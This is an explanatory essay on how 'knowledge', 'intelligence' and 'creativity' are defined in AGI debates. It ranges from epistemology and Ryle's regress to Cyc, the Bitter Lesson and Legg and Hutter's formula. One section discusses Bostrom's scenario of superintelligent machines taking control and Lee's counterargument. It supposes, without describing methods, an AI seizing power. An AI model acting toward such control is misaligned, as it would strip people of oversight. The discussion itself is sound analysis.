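# Intelligence, creativity and knowledge: what the words mean in arguments about artificial general intelligence

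## What do knowledge, intelligence and creativity mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad, roughly human-level mental ability, though definitions differ. People have argued for decades about whether anyone could build one and whether it would be dangerous. Much of the argument relies on the words "intelligence", "creativity" and "knowledge", which philosophers and psychologists have each given several meanings. Some people expect an AGI to be dangerous because it would be so intelligent, while others think no machine will count as an AGI until it is creative. Both positions raise the question of how far intelligence or creativity is a matter of knowing a lot.

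A library, a student and a researcher can illustrate the differences between these ideas. The library holds all existing medical knowledge. The student starts with no knowledge of medicine and learns it in half the usual time. The researcher, who isn't an especially quick learner, finds a cure that is in none of the library's books. In one sense the library has more medical knowledge than either person, yet it has never learned anything and will never treat a patient. The student had the ability to learn quickly before learning any medicine. The researcher has produced new knowledge, which the library can hold once it is published. People could reasonably disagree about which of the three is the most intelligent, because "intelligent" can mean having a large stock of knowledge, learning fast, succeeding at one's goals or being able to explain things.

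### Three senses of "knowledge"

Philosophers have focused mostly on propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, for instance that penicillin kills bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does.

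A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Around the year 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day who see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find real water under a rock. They had grounds for believing there was water there, but they were right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and many philosophers have since looked for a fourth condition that would exclude them. One proposal was that the belief must not be inferred from anything false. But suppose a man sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog there, while a real dog is hidden a few feet away. He is right by luck, yet his belief meets the condition because he hasn't inferred it from anything. No analysis has won wide acceptance. For arguments about machines, though, the missing condition matters less than the requirement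 of belief, because on this analysis something without beliefs, such as a library, knows nothing.

Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as swimming or stitching a wound. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing facts, however many, is not enough to give someone know-how. One of his arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces back to Lewis Carroll, concerns a student who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but cannot see that the one follows from the other. The teacher adds the fact that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More facts won't help, however many the teacher adds, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference.

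Intellectualists disagree. They think knowing how to swim is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. But a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn from the instructor that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong form. Carlotta Pavese compares the right form to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already execute. Critics suspect that this assumes the know-how it is meant to explain, and the comparison does seem to support Ryle in part, since a program is useless without a machine that can carry out the basic steps. If the intellectualists are right, an ability may be a special kind of stored knowledge, whereas Ryle's view implies that storing more knowledge is never enough to produce an ability.

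Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that both of these senses leave out the most important kind of knowledge. His view, critical rationalism, is that knowledge grows by guessing and criticism and that nobody derives theories from data. He distinguished subjective knowledge, which is a state of mind or a disposition to behave, from objective knowledge, which "consists of problems, theories, and arguments as such" (quoted in Irzik 1995, *Popper's epistemology and world three*). *Three Worlds* (Popper 1978) fits this distinction into a larger scheme, in which world 1 contains physical things, world 2 contains experiences, and world 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies and aeroplanes. Two editions of the Bible may look nothing alike as physical objects and still be the same book, which belongs to world 3.

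Popper's materialist friends objected that only the copies exist, along with the memory traces in people's brains, and that he was treating fictions as things. Popper replied using their own standard of what is real. Magnetic fields count as real because they act on physical things, and scientific theories have changed the physical world far more than screwdrivers have. A materialist can still say that the printed pages and the brains caused all of those changes. We can use the term without settling this dispute. People can compare, criticise and correct what a theory states without asking who believes it, and in that sense a library contains knowledge even when nobody is reading.

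### Deutsch's definition

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation, takes Popper's idea further. When the writer Sam Harris asked him what knowledge is, in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch answered that it is information that is "true and useful" about the world. (Information in Claude Shannon's technical sense is much broader and need not be either.) Deutsch added that knowledge, once it has a physical form, tends to remain in physical form. For example, a scientist who writes down several speculations throws away the others but publishes the one that turns out to contain knowledge, and other scientists study it. The sequence of base pairs in a gene also keeps itself in existence, so for Deutsch genes contain knowledge too, although for most of history nobody knew what was in them.

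This account rejects most of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Knowledge doesn't require belief, because a scientist can work with a theory without believing it, much as a judge can apply the law without believing either side. It doesn't require justification either. Deutsch told Harris that there is no such thing as a good reason for a belief; a theory that gets through severe criticism is just one that nobody has discarded yet.

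Whether knowledge must be true is less clear. Molnar (2021), in *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, restates Deutsch's view and drops truth along with the other two conditions. Molnar defines knowledge as information that tends to stay embodied once it is in a suitable system and that helps cause its own copying, while most variants of it do not. Molnar argues against a truth condition using Popper's idea that theories can be closer to the truth or further from it. Newton's mechanics makes some false predictions about the planets, but engineers have built a great deal with it, so it would be odd to deny that it is knowledge. Deutsch's "true" may mean only "containing a good deal of truth", in which case the two versions are close.

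The harder problem is that information can be useful but fail to last, or the reverse. A catchy falsehood about vaccines can spread widely, while a correct proof is lost if the notebook containing it burns. Deutsch's "tends to" allows for exceptions such as the lost proof. A defender of Molnar's version could say that the falsehood embodies a kind of knowledge, about how to get people to repeat things, but that is far from what people want from a medical library.

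### A store, an ability, a process or a product

"Creativity" is ambiguous in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people apply "creative" to a person, a process and a product. The standard definition in psychology starts from the product, which has to be new and valuable. It only has to be new to its maker, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Some philosophers reject the requirement of value, arguing that a torture device can be creative. Here, "creativity" means the ability to produce things that are new and valuable. But the word can also refer to the thing produced, the activity of producing it, or the material the creator had to work with, as when someone says that creativity is just knowing a lot of things to combine.

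Whether creativity is knowledge depends on what "creativity" means. If it means the stock of material a person draws on, such as a composer's command of harmony, then it is trivially knowledge. If it means the ability, the answer depends on whether Ryle or the intellectualists are right, and on Ryle's view creativity is at most a kind of know-how.

Even that may be too much. Berys Gaut argues that nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan, so the creator must begin partly ignorant of the end, the means, or both. Someone who knows how to stitch a wound can predict the result fairly well, while a researcher looking for a cure cannot. In any case, a process is something that happens, so it isn't itself knowledge, although it uses knowledge and may produce some.

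The products of creativity may or may not be knowledge. The new cure is objective knowledge as soon as the researcher writes it down, and it becomes propositional knowledge when a doctor believes it on good grounds. A symphony belongs to Popper's world 3 but is neither true nor false, and it would be a stretch to call it knowledge. Deutsch uses "creativity" more narrowly, for the ability to create new explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of why or how something is so. On that definition the product is always knowledge, but this doesn't imply that the ability is knowledge too.

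### Equivocation and how to test for it

Equivocation is the fallacy of using one word in two senses in one argument. For example, someone might argue that knowledge is power and a medical library holds more knowledge than any doctor, so the library has more power than any doctor. Each premise is plausible on its own, but the first is about knowledge that someone can act on, and the second is about knowledge that is only stored.

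An argument about AGI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone reasons that a machine that knows more than any human is more intelligent than any human, that the more intelligent party gets its way, and that the machine will therefore get its way. "Intelligent" first means having more stored knowledge, then being better at reaching goals. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument needs another premise about how a large store of knowledge leads to success. Using one word for both meanings makes it easy to miss that the premise is absent.

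David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a way to test whether a disagreement is only about a word. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute ends once people separate the two meanings.

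People often cannot define the words they use, but Chalmers's method of elimination does not require them to. The parties to a dispute stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a new sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable parties who agreed that it was true would also accept the original sentence, and if those who agreed that it was false would also reject the original. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about more than the word, and the parties can argue about that sentence directly. Otherwise, the dispute was about the word. For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer will probably still disagree about what he did with the knife when they stop using "murderer". In the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, it is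 hard to find anything the parties still disagree about once they stop using "planet".

Chalmers's shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" is to give each side's definition its own label. Here, knowledge-1 could be justified true belief and knowledge-2 could be Deutsch's useful, lasting information. Harris and Deutsch could presumably agree that the library contains plenty of knowledge-2 and no knowledge-1. Harris suspected partway through their conversation that they were stumbling over a semantic difference. They might still disagree about whether the fact that a theory has survived criticism ever gives anyone a good reason to believe it, which is a narrower question than "What is knowledge?"

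Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) gives similar advice. Its title refers to the party game in which players must describe a word without using it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", it becomes clear that Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means someone hearing them, so they no longer disagree. Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers in that he warns against coining a new word to replace the old one, and wants a description of what one would observe and of the mechanism inside. He also points out that a shared word can hide disagreement. In 2008, many futurists would have agreed that artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years, but without the term they might have found that they expected quite different things.

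The method has limits. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader asked for an account of "Friendly AI", roughly an AI that reliably does good for humanity, without the word "friendly". The reply used the phrase "shared strong attractors" in human aspiration, and the reader banned those words too. Chalmers allows for repeated rounds, but accepts that the vocabulary may run out. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who disagreed about what is good could not restate their disagreement without it, but the disagreement might still be real. A verdict also holds only for the particular people in the dispute. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over, so the verdict deserves some care.

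*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes several opposing views of current AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat, cannot plan or reason well, and do not understand the world. Nguyen attributes such disagreements to people using one term for different facets of intelligence.

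LeCun's claim about planning can be stated without the words "intelligent" and "smart", and anyone who doubts it can test it by giving a system a task with many steps. The dispute over whether these systems understand can also be stated without those words, but "understand" is just as ambiguous. Some people mean by it that a system performs well, others that it has the right internal organisation, and others that it connects with the world through senses and movement. Without the word "understand", part of the dispute disappears, because two people can agree that a system answers questions correctly and has no senses, and differ only over whether to call that understanding. They can still disagree about whether the system contains a working model of the things it writes about, which researchers can investigate by looking inside it. Hinton also thinks that these models can have experiences,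 and there may be no way to restate that claim, since it is hard to say what an experience is in simpler words.

Nguyen is right that people were using one word for several questions, but the disagreement is only partly about words. Nguyen agrees, and adds that clarifying the terms cannot by itself show whether AI systems reason or understand.

Are intelligence and creativity kinds of knowledge, abilities that produce knowledge, or something else? And do arguments about what an AGI would do depend on confusing these terms? We can test any argument about AGI that relies on "intelligent", "creative" or "knows" by replacing the word with a precise description and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

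## Is intelligence a matter of how much one knows?

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have argued, mostly separately, about whether intelligence is a matter of how much one knows, and they don't mean the same thing by "knows". Philosophers have asked whether acting intelligently is only a matter of having propositional knowledge. Psychologists have asked what belongs in an intelligence test, and AI researchers have asked what to put into a machine.

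### Ryle's regress

Ryle's student who can't draw the inference illustrates part of his broader argument against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting truths about how to act. People can consult truths well or badly, so consulting them also takes intelligence. A chess player, for example, may recall a sound maxim that doesn't fit the position. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of consulting, nobody could ever begin.

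The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of the argument with three premises. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it. Using one's knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating that proposition. Suppose a cook makes an omelette. She uses her knowledge of how to make one, which by the first premise is knowledge of some proposition, so she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires knowing and contemplating a second proposition, and so on. She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions to make an omelette.

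Carl Ginet disputed the third premise. When people leave a room, they use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it. The second premise is doubtful too, because it holds only for things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Bringing a fact to mind may also be something people don't do on purpose.

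Brian Weatherson's version of Ryle's regress argument doesn't rely on contemplation. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing is being intelligent, even if the remembering isn't deliberate. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and know-how is knowledge of propositions, then applying the right proposition at the right moment requires knowing another one, and so on. Intellectualists can answer that the driver's remembering is only evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that no further knowledge has to guide it. That stops the regress, but it also seems to concede that something other than a known proposition selects the right fact, which is much of what Ryle wanted to show.

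The modern case for intellectualism comes from grammar. Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows an answer to the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way she could play. But English grammar is unlikely to settle what goes on in a pianist, and critics point out that other languages work differently. The French for "Marie knows how to swim" contains no "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing that never takes a "that" clause. Noë (2005) replied in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their thesis seriously.

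After surgeons removed parts of his brain to relieve epilepsy, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that someone had to tell him what the task was at the start of each trial, and that he could not do it intentionally until then. His performance therefore depended on knowing a fact as well as on whatever he had gained from practice.

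Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, but the two sides have moved closer together. Early intellectualists thought that a ski instructor could know how to do a stunt she was unable to do. More recent ones, including Pavese, think that know-how and ability go together. If they are right, intelligence may well consist of knowledge, but this knowledge would come with abilities that a library lacks. Neither side's view implies that a system acts more intelligently because it stores more propositions.

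### What intelligence tests leave out

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to learn new things and solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. A gifted medical student on the first day of the course has a lot of fluid intelligence but almost no crystallised intelligence in medicine.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first modern intelligence tests in France. Ackerman (1996), in *Adult Intelligence*, explains that they mostly tested processes such as memory and abstract reasoning, rather than what children knew, because they wanted to predict how a child would do at elementary school whatever the child's social background. Later psychologists made the questions harder and gave them to adults. The tests predict school results well, but they predict success at university or at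 work much less well.

Phillip Ackerman thinks this is because adults rarely meet a completely new problem. Most of what they do depends on what they have already learned, and memorising physics formulae is not enough to build a house. He cites evidence that the subject tests in the Graduate Record Examinations, which American universities use for admissions, predict success in graduate school at least as well as aptitude tests do.

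Ackerman (2000), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence*, tested the idea on a larger scale, giving 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 a broad set of knowledge tests along with standard measures of fluid and crystallised intelligence, personality and interests. The middle-aged people knew more than the younger ones in many subjects. Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* reports that scores in physics, chemistry and biology instead fell with age, and that these were the scores most closely related to fluid intelligence. More intellectually curious people tended to know more, even after Ackerman controlled for the standard measures of intelligence. So what people know seems to depend partly on their fluid ability and partly on what they cared enough to apply it to.

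Comparing people of different ages at one time can mislead. Macmillan's psychology textbook summary, *Chapter 21 Summary*, attributes the higher IQ scores of younger adults in such comparisons to improvements in health and education over time. Studies that follow the same people for years find that vocabulary and general knowledge tend to increase until about age 60, while some abilities, such as spatial understanding, decline. If the younger people in Ackerman's sample had better schooling, his main result is more impressive, because they still knew less, but the drop in science scores is less impressive, because schooling might explain some of it.

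In a lecture quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Redefined*, Ackerman said that people of fifty might be more intelligent than people of eighteen "if we give credit for what people 'know'". Two psychologists could agree about everybody's scores and still disagree about whether to give that credit, and by Chalmers's test this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". They could also disagree about which scores best predict how well an adult will do a job. That is a factual question, and some evidence supports Ackerman's view.

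### The knowledge principle

Ackerman thought AI research supported him. Researchers had given up on the General Problem Solver, an early program that relied on general reasoning methods, and had turned to expert systems, which contain hundreds of rules taken from specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) gave the strongest statement of the idea behind expert systems in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. Their "knowledge principle" is that a program does this well mainly because of the specific things it knows about its subject.

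Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For one formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, the geometry of three-dimensional space allowed 42,867,912 structures. The rules of chemical valence reduced that to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left only one structure. A computer 43 million times faster could have searched the whole space, but asking chemists what they knew was much easier.

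Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and suggested that methods of reasoning are also knowledge, which "a standard evaluator" can apply. Ryle would have asked about the evaluator, which can't be another entry in the store because something has to use the entries. Lenat and Feigenbaum were really claiming that the evaluator can be simple and is already well understood, so nearly all of the difference between a clever program and a stupid one lies in what they know. Expert systems gave this empirical claim some support. Mycin, a medical program, reached an expert level by working backwards through its rules in a simple way.

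Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, defined knowledge differently in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), as whatever an observer has to attribute to a system to predict its behaviour, assuming it will do what it knows will achieve its goals. We predict that a friend will turn up at a restaurant because she said she would and knows where it is, and we don't need to know how her brain stores the address. Newell pointed out that a data structure is useless by itself, because something must interpret it. On his definition a library has no knowledge, since it has no goals and does nothing.

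Newell's approach led to an unusual definition of intelligence. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) define a system as intelligent to the extent that it makes full use of the knowledge it has, however much or little that is. They treat the range of goals it can pursue and things it can learn as a separate matter, generality. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses would therefore be highly intelligent but have almost no generality. Most people would hesitate to call such a program intelligent, but the definition distinguishes what a system knows from how well it uses that knowledge, which the knowledge principle does not. Lenat and Feigenbaum could accept that distinction and still say that a lack of knowledge was what limited programs in practice.

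### Cyc

Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. Douglas Lenat thought that such programs needed common sense, meaning the huge number of facts too obvious to put in an encyclopedia, such as that water flows downhill. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write all of these facts down in a form that a computer could reason with.

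Lenat did not leave the machine to learn this knowledge itself because he thought a program had to know a lot before it could keep learning. His earlier program AM had started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and it produced hundreds of surprises. But AM and its successor Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries, which Lenat attributed to their knowing too little. He concluded that people would have to enter a large "seed" of knowledge by hand. The system could then learn faster by reading, and do its own research once it reached the limits of human knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that about a million "frames", or structured entries, would cover nearly everything people know, and that fewer than a million would be enough to make a significant difference. They estimated that entering them would take 200 person-years of work over roughly a decade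 and cost about $50 million.

By the mid-1990s Lenat believed the project was close to the second stage. "We are now moving toward the transition point", Lenat (1995) wrote, and he had high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years. The project never made that transition. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts its final size at about 30 million assertions, its cost at $200 million, and the labour at 2,000 person-years, ten times the original estimate.

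Cyc's company kept the system closed, which *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests may be why outsiders showed little interest. The secrecy gives Cyc's defenders some excuse, since it makes it hard to say what the system could do, but Liu thinks it also made things worse and finds no evidence of general intelligence after forty years. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) defended the approach on other grounds. They argued that a language model produces plausible text that may be wrong, whereas a system like Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from, and they wanted to combine the two. This is a good argument for explicit knowledge when people need to check an answer, but making it means giving up the hope that a large enough store of such knowledge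 would be intelligent by itself.

Cyc's failure counts against entering knowledge by hand much more than against the knowledge principle. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that projects like Cyc failed because trained people had to write every rule, and that language models can now write the rules while a formal system checks them. If that works on a large scale, the problem with Cyc was getting enough knowledge into it, and we still wouldn't know whether enough knowledge in that form would have produced intelligence.

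### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while and then holds back progress. He argues that these systems fall behind general methods that can use ever more computing power, namely search (the systematic exploration of possibilities) and learning.

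One of his examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also abandoned their hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

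Sutton chose successes that support his view, and they can't show that hand-built knowledge always does worse. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss, and Cyc fits it. Sutton objects to people putting knowledge into machines, but he doesn't deny that a machine that plays Go well knows a lot about Go. He and Lenat disagree about where the knowledge should come from, and the slogan that computing power beats knowledge obscures this.

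### Which side do language models support?

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to enter facts such as "water flows downhill" by hand. In this respect language models support Sutton's view, and they refute Lenat's belief that a machine could learn by reading only if people first built a seed of knowledge by hand. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had also listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes.

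The text that language models are trained on is a record of what people have found out. Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a language model contains a great deal of what we have discovered. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a program needs to know an enormous number of ordinary things to deal with everyday language. Some researchers class language models with libraries, as cultural technologies that give people access to what others know.

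A language model trained on more text may perform better because of the knowledge in that text or because of the extra computing power used in training. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than half as many adjustable parameters, after training on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 300 billion. But the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Chinchilla also used nearly twice as much of it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

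*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a more recent test of hand-built guidance, in which language models were trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked examples. A model with 104 billion parameters needed an extra reward that the researchers had designed to make it lay out its reasoning and check its answers. A model with a trillion parameters picked up these habits without it. Sutton would have predicted this. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before this kind of training starts, so the result doesn't show that the larger model could have managed without knowledge.

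Language models also make the original question harder to state. Cyc stored its assertions separately from the program that drew inferences from them, but a language model uses the same parameters to name the capital of Austria and to write a proof. If "knowledge" means everything that training put into those parameters, the model's intelligence is a matter of what it knows, but only because the word now includes its abilities. If "knowledge" means facts that the model can state, two models with the same facts could differ greatly in what they can do with them. François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, would count neither the facts nor the existing skills as intelligence.

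### Lee's argument from chess

The journalist Timothy B. Lee used the importance of knowledge to argue against fears of an AI takeover in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI, in late 2023. He was responding mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines might surpass people in nearly every mental task, as they had in chess, and then take control. By 2023 the best chess program was rated 3545, compared with 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player.

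Lee thinks chess is a misleading example because the players can see everything and the rules are simple and fixed, so a program can look ahead and more computing power always helps. In translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. He therefore predicts that AI systems will start to level off at around human performance on many tasks, because they will have reached the limits of human knowledge. He compares them to a physics student who has reached those limits after 20 textbooks and won't become superhuman by reading 180 more. He also predicts that no single system will be best at everything, because knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. He expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets, armies to keep their knowledge of weapons to themselves, and power to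 stay widely spread.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had made the same exception for chess in 1987, when they allowed that a fast enough machine might beat every human without much knowledge. But one of Lee's readers replied that even simple chess programs depend on knowledge. People learned from experience, not from the rules, that a queen is worth nine points, and they put that knowledge into the programs until DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

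AlphaZero is a serious problem for Lee's argument, because it used computing power to produce knowledge. A machine can do this wherever it can easily check its own guesses. The rules of chess determine who has won, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, and a programmer's tests show whether a piece of code works. In these areas a machine need not be limited to what is in the textbooks. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, so Lee's first prediction has failed in mathematics. His own example suggests why, since the physics student starts doing research when she runs out of textbooks, and her progress then depends only on how fast she can do it.

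His argument is much stronger where the answers have to come from experiments. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and the results determine which experiments to do next. Bostrom told Lee that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work even when some of the measurements are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. That would reduce the number of experiments but not remove the need for them, and the size of the reduction probably varies a lot from one problem to another.

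The second prediction has a different problem. One system can learn about both French literature and rockets, even though facts about the first don't help with the second, and that system can be copied cheaply. The strongest systems in late 2026 are general-purpose models from a handful of companies, and the same model can write software, translate a novel and prove a theorem. Lee is right that a lot of valuable knowledge is in private databases and people's heads, where no model has read it. But the people who have that knowledge can give a general-purpose model access to it, and have good commercial reasons to. An army, for example, might give its weapons designs to the model its engineers use every day, even if it would never share them with a rogue AI.

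## Can intelligence be defined and measured apart from knowledge?

A language model stores its facts and its abilities in the same parameters, so nobody can remove its knowledge and measure the intelligence that remains. Several researchers have instead tried to define intelligence by observable behavior, such as how well a system reaches goals or how quickly it learns a new skill. If one of these definitions worked, "intelligent" would have a precise meaning that didn't depend on how much a system knew.

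### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and decided that what they had in common was an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, such as a person or a program. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess is an environment if winning earns a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine". The sum covers every such environment that a computer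 could in principle simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent, even if the answer sometimes turns out to be 58. *Universal Intelligence* also describes a game in which a stranger points at \$10 notes one at a time and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, and the stranger, as planned from the start, shoots them. Someone who hadn't noticed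 the pattern might say no and live. On this view, intelligence is making the choices most likely to succeed given what one has seen, which is why the formula averages over many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives Deep Blue, the chess computer, a very low score. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which rewards followed which actions and repeats the best action 90% of the time.

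As a toy example of the sum, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.5 in each. The specialist's total is 0.25, and the generalist's is half the sum of the weights, or about 0.20, so the specialist is more intelligent by this measure.

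An environment that is simple to describe on one reference machine may be complicated to describe on another, just as some programming languages can do in one line what takes fifty lines in another. On a different reference machine, the complexities might be 5, 3 and 2 bits.

| Reference machine | Complexities (bits) | Weights | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.5 in each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
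| Original | 2, 3, 5 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| New | 5, 3, 2 | 0.031, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The generalist now wins easily, although neither agent has changed in any way.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. Any reference machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of that program. In the toy example the change was at most 3 bits, enough to change a weight by a factor of eight. A change of 100 bits would change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor if the machines were simple and the agents highly intelligent.

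Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It gets the highest possible score because it always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under the formula's own weights. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the action AIXI takes first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. One reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. On another machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

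In sequence prediction, a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, after which the predictions are fine. An agent may never recover from a bad choice, because one action can be irreversible, or because it expects disaster if it tries anything new and so never finds out that it was wrong.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the mathematical object he was looking for doesn't exist. Another option is to require a short translation program to and from a standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. A person would probably outscore a thermostat on any machine chosen for ordinary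 reasons, but the result of a closer comparison, such as one between a person and a chatbot, could easily depend on the machine.

The formula also fails to separate intelligence from knowledge, because it does not depend on how an agent chooses its actions. Leike and Hutter, whose version gives less weight to later rewards, note that an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do for a fixed number of steps at the start. If each step could bring any of ten observations, a table covering 20 steps would need about 10¹⁹ entries. An agent with a large enough table would still count as highly intelligent, though it would never learn anything.

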